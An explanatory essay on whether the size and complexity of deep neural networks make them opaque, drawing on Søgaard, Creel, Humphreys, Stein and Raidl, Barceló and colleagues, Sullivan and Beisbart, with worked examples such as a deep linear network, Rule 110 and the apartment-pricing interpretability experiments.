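# Model complexity and opacity in deep networks: whether they are the same thing, and how simple the learned representations are

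## What do "complex" and "opaque" mean for a neural network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. A computer sets the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, by fitting them to examples. Such networks translate text, recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and write computer code. Many image classifiers have millions of parameters, and language models have billions. Deep networks therefore have a reputation as black boxes, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings nobody can follow. Some scientists go further and doubt that anything so large and hard to follow could explain how the world works. People who make these criticisms often use "complex" and "opaque" together, as if either implied the other. But each word has several meanings, and whether one implies the other depends on which meanings are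 intended.

### Networks and training

The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. This function is usually nonlinear; a common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activations that an input produces there is the network's representation of that input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

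In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use "architecture" to mean the number of neurons, their arrangement and the activation function. The architecture determines a model class, the set of all functions that the network could compute under some setting of its weights. Training selects one of these, the learned function.

To train a network, researchers first choose a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs lie from the right answers. The usual method of reducing the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

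new weight = old weight − ε × slope,

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a toy model with one weight, output = w × input, and one training example in which the input is 2 and the right answer 6. With the squared error as the loss, a starting value of w = 1 gives a loss of (6 − 2)² = 16 and a slope of −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w ever closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A large network goes through the same arithmetic for every weight, with the complication that the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others.

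A network can fit its training examples perfectly and fail on everything else, so researchers test it on data they kept out of training. Good performance on that data is called generalisation. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. Such an exact fit is called interpolation. Measures against poor generalisation are called regularisation. Jeong and Han's lecture slides, *Regularization*, quote a textbook definition that includes any change to the learning algorithm that aims to lower error on new data but not on the training data. One can shrink the model class or add a penalty that keeps the weights small, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains. Deliberate measures like these are explicit regularisation. Training can also favour some solutions over others that fit equally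 well, even without a penalty. This is implicit regularisation, which Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, describe as a tendency to fit the data "with models of low-complexity".

### Where the complexity sits

A neural network can be complex in its parameters, in the function it learns, or in its representations, and the three can differ widely. The number of parameters is the easiest to see and is fixed before training begins. It does not determine the complexity of the learned function, since one network can learn a straight line while another of the same size learns a very irregular curve. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) draws a related distinction that researchers often overlook, between measures that cover every function in the model class and measures that cover only the function selected by training. The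 complexity of a representation depends on how many independent patterns of activation the hidden layers use and how those patterns relate to the task. Researchers disagree about how to measure all of these, and *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that model complexity has no universal definition.

Take a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and one output. Leave out the bias terms and the nonlinear activation functions, so that each neuron simply passes on its weighted sum. There are 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer, 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 between the hidden layers, and 1,000 leading to the output, which makes 1,011,000 in all. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the tables (matrices) of weights for the three stages and x is the list of ten inputs, then

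output = W₃W₂W₁x.

We can multiply the three matrices together before any input arrives, because grouping the multiplications differently doesn't change the result. The product is a single row of ten numbers, a₁ to a₁₀, so the whole network computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀x₁₀. Training can change only the values of these ten numbers, not the form of the sum. If the inputs describe a house and the output is a price, a₁ might be the amount that each additional square metre adds to the estimate. Networks without activation functions are called deep linear networks, and Wendin and Altafini state that they can express no more than an ordinary linear system, such as a least-squares regression.

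Many settings of the weights give the same ten numbers. Doubling every weight in W₁ and halving every weight in W₂ leaves the output unchanged for every input. So does replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. These changes do alter the representation in the first hidden layer. Its 1,000 activations are all mixtures of the same ten inputs, so they vary in at most ten independent directions, but within that limit they can take almost any form.

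Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the extent of this freedom for linear networks with one hidden layer. In one task, the network has to link items to their positions in a hierarchy. From the weight settings that solve the task perfectly, they picked one whose hidden-layer representations of the items form the shape of an elephant. Someone who looked only at the hidden layer would find a lot of structure that has nothing to do with the hierarchy. Requiring the solution with the smallest weights reduces the freedom. The data then determine how similar the representations of any two items are, and the pattern can vary only by rotating or reflecting as a whole. Low error on new data does not guarantee this. In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that the same principles apply to nonlinear networks.

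The million-weight network is a counterexample to a general rule, but it does not show that practical networks learn simple functions. Practical networks have nonlinear activation functions, so their matrices do not collapse into one. Their learned functions may well be complicated, but that has to be checked separately. Very few parameters can also produce a very complicated function. Stein and Raidl discuss the logistic map, a rule from population biology that turns a number x into r·x·(1 − x), with r as its only parameter. With r = 4, ten applications of the rule turn 0.51 into 0.53049 and 0.52 into 0.99577. Plotted against the starting value, the result after ten applications has 512 peaks.

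### What opacity is

Philosophers of science began discussing opacity in connection with computer simulations, before deep networks became common. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so a process may be opaque to one person but not another, and may become transparent later. It also depends on which elements count as relevant. In Humphreys's example, one reader regards a step in a mathematical proof as part of the justification, while another regards it as too trivial to matter.

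Humphreys attributed the opacity of simulations to computations so fast and complex that no group of humans could reproduce or understand them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel disagrees about speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can read the code and logs afterwards. She thinks size and complexity make that checking infeasible. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, she sets aside secrecy and lack of training, which are different kinds of obstacle, and asks what can remain hidden from skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three things, any of which these people may know without knowing the others.

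Creel defines opacity as a lack of transparency, which can be functional, structural or run transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Large climate models often lack it because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that work for no principled reason. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists who implemented the same model with two standard software packages found coding errors that nobody had noticed when each package was used alone. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run on particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

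A neural network can be transparent in one of these senses and opaque in another. Someone with the weights and an image can trace the response of every neuron and arrive at the network's classification. In that sense, the code is transparent, at least for smaller networks. But the tracing doesn't make clear why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so the network remains functionally opaque. Creel adds that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces, and that functional transparency can refer to either.

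Opacity needs a separate name for each of those two algorithms. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives this output for this input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced its parameters. If a bank's network turns down a loan, for example, questions about inference ask which facts in the application led to the refusal and how they combined, while questions about training ask which past loans pushed the weights to their present values. The definition of training-opaque comes from Anders Søgaard. Stein and Raidl cite it but use a broader notion, learning opacity, which covers any lack of understanding of how the weights behave during training. The philosopher Florian Boge similarly distinguishes opacity about what a network has learned from opacity about how it alters its function in response to data.

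Whether the million-weight network is opaque on these definitions depends partly on what an expert may do to it before looking at it, which "on inspection" doesn't specify. An expert who inspects the 1,011,000 weights as they are stored cannot say why a house received its estimate. Once a computer has multiplied the matrices, which takes a fraction of a second, the same expert can explain the estimate completely with ten numbers. Humphreys's definition accommodates this rather well because it ties opacity to a time. It is harder to work out where the weights came from. If there is enough data and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the ten numbers are those of an ordinary least-squares regression, and any statistician could explain their origin. But infinitely many other values of the individual weights would give the same ten numbers. Which of these solutions training reaches depends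 on where it started, as Wendin and Altafini explain, and the starting weights are usually random.

### From size to explanation

The common suspicion about deep networks can now be put as an argument in steps:

1. A deep network has a very large number of parameters.
2. So the function it computes is complicated.
3. So the model is opaque.
4. So it cannot explain the phenomenon that it predicts.

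Each of these inferences can fail separately. The million-weight network shows that a large parameter count doesn't guarantee a complex function. A complicated function may not make a model opaque, either. Ten rounds of the logistic map give a curve with 512 peaks, but anyone can work out by hand why 0.51 leads to 0.53049. Creel would object that following one path is not the same as understanding the whole, and that seems right, though here the whole rule fits on one line. Size might also make a model opaque even if its function is simple, and Søgaard has proposed testing this by adding one property at a time to a transparent model.

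The last step is the most intuitive. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and they have considered leaving part of the sorting to deep networks. Creel quotes two researchers who expected such a classifier to be "of limited usefulness" for insight into new physics. She points out that, on some leading accounts, a mechanistic explanation requires knowledge of a system's parts and their causal relations, which the inputs and outputs of a black box do not provide. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues instead that understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by opacity itself.

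A model can also be easy to understand without explaining what it predicts. Ray Fair's classic model of elections implies that the party in power will win again if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, and it is easy to see why the model predicts a win in a boom year, so the model is not inference-opaque. But political scientists do not accept it as a satisfying theory until someone can explain how a strong economy leads people to vote for the party in power.

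## Does size alone make a model opaque?

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard lists five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of deep networks. The networks are large, they compute with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols, and they are nonlinear. Their hidden neurons have no assigned meaning, which Søgaard calls instrumentality. They also learn incrementally, from small batches of examples that usually arrive in random order. To test whether a property is sufficient for opacity, Søgaard adds it to a transparent model and checks whether the model becomes opaque. The reverse test, removing a property from a deep network and checking whether it becomes transparent, fails if several properties cause opacity, because the remaining ones can keep the network opaque.

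### One property at a time

Søgaard starts from decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers small enough that people can train them by hand and follow every decision. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules learned from data. One of his examples puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. A Naive Bayes classifier treats each feature of the input as a separate piece of evidence. To classify a product review as positive or negative, it would take each word in the review, find the share of positive and of negative training reviews that contain it, and combine these figures.

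Even if the Naive Bayes classifier grows to a million features, its decisions on short reviews can be easy to explain. If a positive review contains four positive words and two negative ones, the explanation is that the four outweigh the two, and eight against four is still manageable. In longer reviews, though, more words matter than anyone can hold in memory, and often no short list of words settles the outcome. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. He does not think it is sufficient for training-opacity, because each number in the classifier is still a proportion that someone could recompute by counting reviews.

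Continuity and nonlinearity do not by themselves make a model opaque. Naive Bayes classifiers use continuous probabilities and decision trees are nonlinear, yet small ones are transparent. The most common activation function is as simple as a tax that starts at a threshold. Søgaard chains two such rules. Let f be 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise. Then let the output be 4f + 3 if f is above 15, and x otherwise. A patient reader can work out that the output is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond. No one could work through a long chain this way, but Søgaard attributes that to its length, which he counts as size.

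He treats instrumentality similarly. A hidden neuron combines several inputs into one quantity, as scientists routinely do. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A small decision tree does not become opaque because one of its rules refers to mass. Mixtures of thousands of inputs are harder to understand, but again because of their size.

Søgaard reaches the opposite verdicts on incrementality, which he thinks can make training opaque but has no bearing on inference-opacity. For example, a model might have one weight, output = w × input, and two training examples that both have the input 1. The right answer is 0 in one and 1 in the other, as can happen with noisy data. If w starts at 0, the loss is squared error and the learning rate is 0.25, each step moves w halfway to the current right answer. Training on the example with the answer 0 first gives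 a final w of 0.5, while training on it second gives 0.25. With millions of examples in an unrecorded order, experts cannot say how even a two-weight model got its values. Søgaard makes an exception for algorithms that guarantee the same result in any order, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees one example at a time. Inference-opacity is unaffected because random initialisation could in principle produce a network with exactly the same weights without any training, and that network would be just as easy or hard to follow.

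Søgaard argues against attributing opacity to a combination of properties. He points out that some deep networks have no nonlinear activation functions and others use only binary weights. Other methods also combine size, instrumentality and incrementality, among them online random forests, which are collections of voting decision trees that change as data arrive. Small versions of these are transparent. He has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and conjectures that none exist.

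### Large models with short summaries

The million-weight linear network reduces to ten numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that size alone makes a model opaque. Søgaard's argument about long reviews requires that many words matter and that no short list of them is enough, which is a narrower condition than having many parameters. Size seems to obstruct understanding only when the model has no short, faithful summary, or when nobody has found one.

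Søgaard's own proposal for reducing opacity points the same way. He compares it to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. A good summary of a network would make the following sum as small as possible:

discrepancy from the original network + λ × size of the summary,

where λ sets how much brevity is worth. For the linear network, a summary of ten numbers has no discrepancy at all. The summaries that researchers have for practical networks are much worse. Pruning can remove 19 of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, but out of a million weights that still leaves 50,000. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, are short enough to read but often unreliable. Researchers can also train a smaller network to imitate a large one. This often works well, though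 the smaller network may itself be too big to understand.

Scorzato is less hopeful in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. He argues that a model's assumptions have an epistemic complexity that no human can reduce, whatever their language or skill. He thinks the high epistemic complexity of deep networks limits both how interpretable they are and how well anyone can estimate the reliability of their predictions. But he accepts that networks with far more parameters than training examples predict well, and that nobody can dismiss them "based on naive parameter counting". Both positions depend on how short a faithful description of a practical network can be, which cannot be determined from the number of stored weights.

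### A small model that is hard to explain

Søgaard's conjecture about small models runs into trouble with Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a table with eight entries. The table gives the next value of a cell from the current values of its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour:

| Current three cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
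|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 turns a single 1 surrounded by zeros into 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111, growing to the left. Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that the rule is capable of universal computation, and Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004. Cook used a background of 14 cells that repeats along the row. Some small patterns stay still against this background while others move across it, and they change in regular ways when they collide. Cook used the stationary patterns to store data and the moving ones to carry instructions. Rule 110 can therefore run any computer program, given the right starting row. No general method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method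 can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Rule 110 can be compared with a trained model by treating a starting row as the input and the value of one chosen cell after t steps as the output. This output depends on 2t + 1 starting cells, and computing it step by step takes t² look-ups in the same eight-entry table, which is 100 look-ups for ten steps and a million for a thousand. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is among the hardest problems that computers can solve efficiently, so a general shortcut is unlikely.

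Whether this model is inference-opaque depends on what counts as explaining its output. If a step-by-step trace is enough, the model is transparent, since each value follows from three values in the row before. The answer changes if experts have to explain what about the starting row led to the output. Suppose the row encodes a program that tests whether a number is prime. Someone who knows only the eight entries could reproduce every step without learning that the final 1 means "prime". In Creel's terms, they would lack functional transparency.

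Søgaard needs the more demanding reading. His definition asks experts to say why, in general, an input leads to an output, and he counts large networks as opaque even though someone could print out all their operations. If a complete trace does not explain a large network, it does not explain a long run of Rule 110 either. Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, so by his definitions Rule 110 is a small model that is inference-opaque. He could reply, as he does about long chains of threshold rules, that a million look-ups make a model large. That would save the conjecture, but "size" would then mean the length of the computation. The difference between parameter count and computation length may not matter much in an ordinary feed-forward network, which takes a fixed number of steps for each input. It matters more in networks that apply the same weights repeatedly.

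Some experimental evidence supports counting operations. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, or after a small change to the input. The models were of kinds that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

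### How hard it is to compute an explanation

A computer can search for explanations that would take a person too long to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard that search is for different classes of model. For models whose features and outputs are all yes or no, they studied several questions about a decision, such as a refused loan. What is the smallest number of changes to the application that would reverse the decision? What is the smallest set of facts in the application that would guarantee the decision whatever the rest contained (a "sufficient reason")? If only some facts are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval?

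The first two questions are easy to answer for a linear model. For example, a bank might approve a loan when 4A + 3B + 2C + D is at least 5, where each letter is 1 if the applicant meets a certain condition and 0 if not. An applicant who meets only A, B and C scores 9. We can find the fewest changes that reverse the approval by removing the largest contributions first. Removing A leaves 5, which is still enough, and removing B as well leaves 2, so two changes are needed. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of conditions that guarantees approval. A alone guarantees only 4 points, but A and B together guarantee 7, whatever the values of C and D. This shortcut fails in a multilayer network because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

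| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a proposed sufficient reason valid? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions that lead to approval | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" here means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that fast for problems with the other labels, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P is a class of counting problems.

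Three of the four questions are harder to answer for networks than for linear models, and all four are harder for networks than for trees. On the fourth question, Barceló and colleagues found that the count can be approximated efficiently for a linear model but probably not for a network. The results do not rank trees against linear models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which Søgaard uses as a standard of transparency.

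These results also complicate his verdicts because they describe how the work grows as models get larger. With ten yes-or-no features, there are only 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all, whatever the model. With a million features, the ranking method still works for a linear model, but the search may be infeasible for a network. Size therefore adds more difficulty in combination with nonlinearity than it does alone, and one cannot discover this by adding properties to a small model one at a time. Depth may matter too. Barceló and colleagues proved that, if the precision of the weights is limited and a further conjecture about complexity classes holds, the smallest-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

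These results concern the worst case in a whole class of models. A particular network may be far easier to explain, for instance if it has learned a nearly linear function. An explanation that a computer finds quickly may also be useless to people, since a smallest sufficient reason could include thousands of features. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure of interpretability as definitive, and they point out that the comparison depends on which questions one picks. Their questions are about single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to the overall logic of trees, linear models and networks, and notes that a model's local and global interpretability need not be related in any obvious way. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies complexity theory to models that combine many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained*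 (2025) applies it to models that add up separate contributions from their features.

### What people do with a transparent model

It is natural to assume that a small model with visible workings helps the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, whom they recruited online. The task was to estimate the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Some participants had a model with two features and others a model with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions were the same for almost every apartment in the test. The two-feature model was

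price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group of 252 who worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the others went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who could see all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none, although eight is a tiny number by the standards of deep learning. The second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, showed the same pattern.

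Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the black-box model with eight features, although they would have done better to follow either. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching the model's mistakes. The researchers invented one test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, and participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million, which is surely far too high. People who saw coefficients stayed closer to this figure than people who did not. According to a later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, those with the transparent two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. The two-feature model also overvalued a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms by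 $541,000. Visible coefficients again made people's estimates worse, and participants without any model did better than those with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the suspicion more directly by showing some of its 800 participants a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among participants who got the warning.

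The participants were laypeople and the model was linear, so the experiments cannot establish what experts could learn from a deep network. They show that a model can be transparent by Søgaard's definition and still mislead its users. The researchers themselves learned much more from the coefficients. They chose the odd apartments because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

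### Opacity that comes from training

Søgaard's account of training-opacity suggests that engineers could remedy it by saving the starting weights, the data and the order of the examples, so that anyone could rerun the training and watch every weight change. Stein and Raidl argue that the process would still be hard to understand. They accept that researchers can have complete access to it, since the learning algorithm accurately describes how the weights change. But even experts can rarely predict what a change in the set-up will do without running the training. Stein and Raidl attribute this difficulty to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

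Deep networks can be sensitive to their initial weights. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio ran experiments in which they changed only the range from which they drew these weights. With one activation function, the error on test data differed by up to 12% between the two ranges. Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that learned its task under one initialization scheme but failed under another.

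Feedback between weights makes training even harder to understand, because each change to one weight alters the gradients used to update the others. Researchers struggle to find a tractable theory of how all the weights evolve in realistic networks, so they rely on repeated experiments and statistics, with the usual risk that results do not replicate. Training also depends on the data in ways that are hard to anticipate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang found that changing a single training image, too slightly for people to see, altered a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

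Stein and Raidl are describing dynamical complexity, which is a property of a process that unfolds over time and does not depend on the number of parameters as such. The logistic map has just one parameter, yet it is sensitive to its starting value, so a smaller network is not necessarily easier to predict. Stein and Raidl add that removing any of the three features would fundamentally change how networks learn, and they conclude that some of the opacity "may be irreducible".

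Even if nobody can remove the causes of the difficulty, people may still understand the process at a coarser level, as Stein and Raidl themselves suggest. For example, nobody can follow every hunt in a forest, but the Lotka–Volterra equations describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together. Similarly, if the million-weight linear network trains fully on enough data, a statistician can explain its ten numbers without following the individual weights.

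## Can a model that nobody fully understands explain anything?

A statistician who uses ten numbers to explain a regression with a million weights leaves out the weights themselves. Many philosophers of science think that good models also explain by leaving things out. A model of a falling stone that ignores air resistance is slightly false, but it isolates what makes the most difference, and anyone who understands it can work out what would happen if the stone fell from twice the height or on the Moon. Deep networks look like the opposite kind of model, and scientists who use them seem to trade understanding for better predictions.

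Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists don't have to make this exchange. In her view, they can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if they have only a rough grasp of the model itself, as long as link uncertainty is low, meaning that good evidence connects the model to the phenomenon.

### Segregation on a checkerboard

Her argument starts from a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become racially segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent households of two races, and left some squares empty to represent vacant houses. Each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own race, and moves to the nearest empty square if they are not. A household with eight neighbours therefore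 stays only if at least three of them are of its own race. The process repeats until no household has to move. Even these mild preferences produce a segregated board.

Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of a real city would need evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model, and the tests that W. A. V. Clark published in 1991 and 1992 gave the model only limited support. If researchers had found instead that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would explain no real city, even though anyone can follow every move on the board. Transparency is therefore not enough for explanation, as Ray Fair's election model also showed.

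Sullivan argues that full transparency is not necessary either. Programmers have implemented Schelling's model in many ways, and their choice of programming language makes no difference to what the model explains. If the program picks at random which household moves next, nobody can predict where a particular household will end up, but that doesn't matter because the explanation concerns the overall pattern. Similarly, a climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't need to know whether the program keeps a running product or stores up the multiplications and carries them out at the end, because both methods give the same answer.

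She accepts that if people knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, they would learn nothing about preferences from Schelling's model. But its users also know the rule that produces the pattern, and lack only details that make no difference. The limit matters more for deep networks, because their users know how training works but often don't know the rule it produced, which may be exactly what an explanation needs. Most deep networks lack what Creel calls functional transparency, which Schelling's model has.

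### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan replies that deep networks are not black boxes at the highest level. Their builders choose the architecture and the learning method, and they have statistical reasons to expect good results on new cases. They can use saliency maps to catch a network that relies on the wrong thing, such as snow in the background of wolf photographs. She thinks this rough knowledge is enough to make understanding possible. How much understanding people gain depends on the link, and she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

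Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. Because of this evidence, Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and may reveal visual signs that nobody had noticed. This understanding is limited, because most of the training photographs showed white skin and the network is unreliable on other skin tones.

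Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people, has a weaker link to the illnesses it predicts. "We can build these models," Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, said of such networks, "but we don't know how they work." The researchers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, using records up to 2013 to predict diagnoses in 2014, and it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers attributed this to doctors screening for diabetes at routine check-ups, which means that the frequency of tests reveals little about who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Such a network may predict an illness without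 indicating what causes it. She concludes that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records, and that it suggests hypotheses to test in clinical trials and long-term studies.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photographs from dating websites to train a network to classify people as gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it distinguished a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time and a gay woman from a straight woman 83% of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that sexual orientation originates in exposure to hormones before birth, which would also affect the face. But they acknowledged that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Other research also counts against the theory. Sullivan argues that the network cannot explain why people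 differ in sexual orientation, however well it classifies faces.

Her comparison works like a controlled experiment. If the three networks are equally opaque but understanding varies, something other than opacity must explain the variation. Opacity could still reduce understanding in all three cases. If three plants grow in the same poor soil with different amounts of light, the light explains why they differ, but better soil might have helped them all.

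Sullivan considers how much of the understanding in the melanoma case comes from the network and how much from dermatology. She answers that evidence for a link does not make the model redundant. Schelling's model still shows why people with certain preferences end up living apart, even after others have confirmed that people have those preferences. This answer suits Schelling's model better than the melanoma network, because anyone can explain how the preferences produce the pattern.

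### What explanatory understanding requires

In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that explaining why something actually happens also requires some understanding of the network. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that people often set this requirement because they suspect that networks rely on accidental correlations even when they seem to have captured real dependencies.

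In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks when a scientist who has merely trained a network and used it to predict an event also understands why the event happened. He draws most of his conditions from existing philosophical accounts. The scientist needs an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to a description of the event and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be correct, or at least fit the data in central respects. The scientist must accept it and be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different. Beisbart adds that the scientist needs good reason to accept the explanation, a condition that few existing accounts mention.

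Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast four weather variables across the globe, with almost no meteorology built in. The forecasts from 32 such networks together were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model. Beisbart reconstructs a prediction of this kind as an argument:

1. At an earlier time, the weather variables had the values x.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones in the way given by f, the function that the network computes.
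3. So the later values are f(x).

The network contributes only to step 2, which as it stands describes neither a law nor a cause. One can write a conventional weather simulation in the same form, but its builders know that the argument contains physical laws because they put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The network may contain something equivalent, but its users cannot tell, so they have no explanation that they could accept or reason with.

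The comparison with simulations partly supports Sullivan. A simulation may be opaque in Humphreys's sense, but Beisbart thinks it can still explain because scientists know which laws it contains. For a network, they lack an informative description of what it does in terms of the thing it predicts. He argues that low link uncertainty would not supply one, because even overwhelming evidence that the forecasts are right would only confirm step 2 without making it more informative.

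Sullivan could answer that accurate forecasts do not establish a link on their own. She asks for evidence that the dependencies a model uncovers are the ones at work in the world. Beisbart finds her definition unclear on this point, but the stricter reading fits what she writes about Deep Patient, which predicts well but has a weak link. But nobody can gather this evidence without some idea of which dependencies the model has uncovered. The disagreement is then about whether scientists can identify those dependencies without understanding how the network works.

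### Checking the link from outside

Suppose dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside moles that worry them, so that a ruler appears in 80% of the photographs of melanomas and 20% of those of healthy moles. A network that looked only for rulers would classify 80% of the photographs correctly, and it would do just as well on new photographs from the same clinics. The medical evidence linking the look of moles to cancer would be irrelevant to its classifications, because the network would be ignoring the moles. Establishing the link between a network and the disease therefore also requires finding out what the network responds to.

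But researchers can do this without examining the weights. They could crop the rulers out of some photographs, add them to others and see whether the classifications change. Beisbart discusses a similar method in climate science, where Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger used a random forest that had learned to relate the Earth's surface temperature to factors that alter how much energy flows into the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences. If the model is accurate, this result suggests that human activity causes at least part of the warming. Beisbart agrees that researchers can learn this much without knowing in detail how a model works internally.

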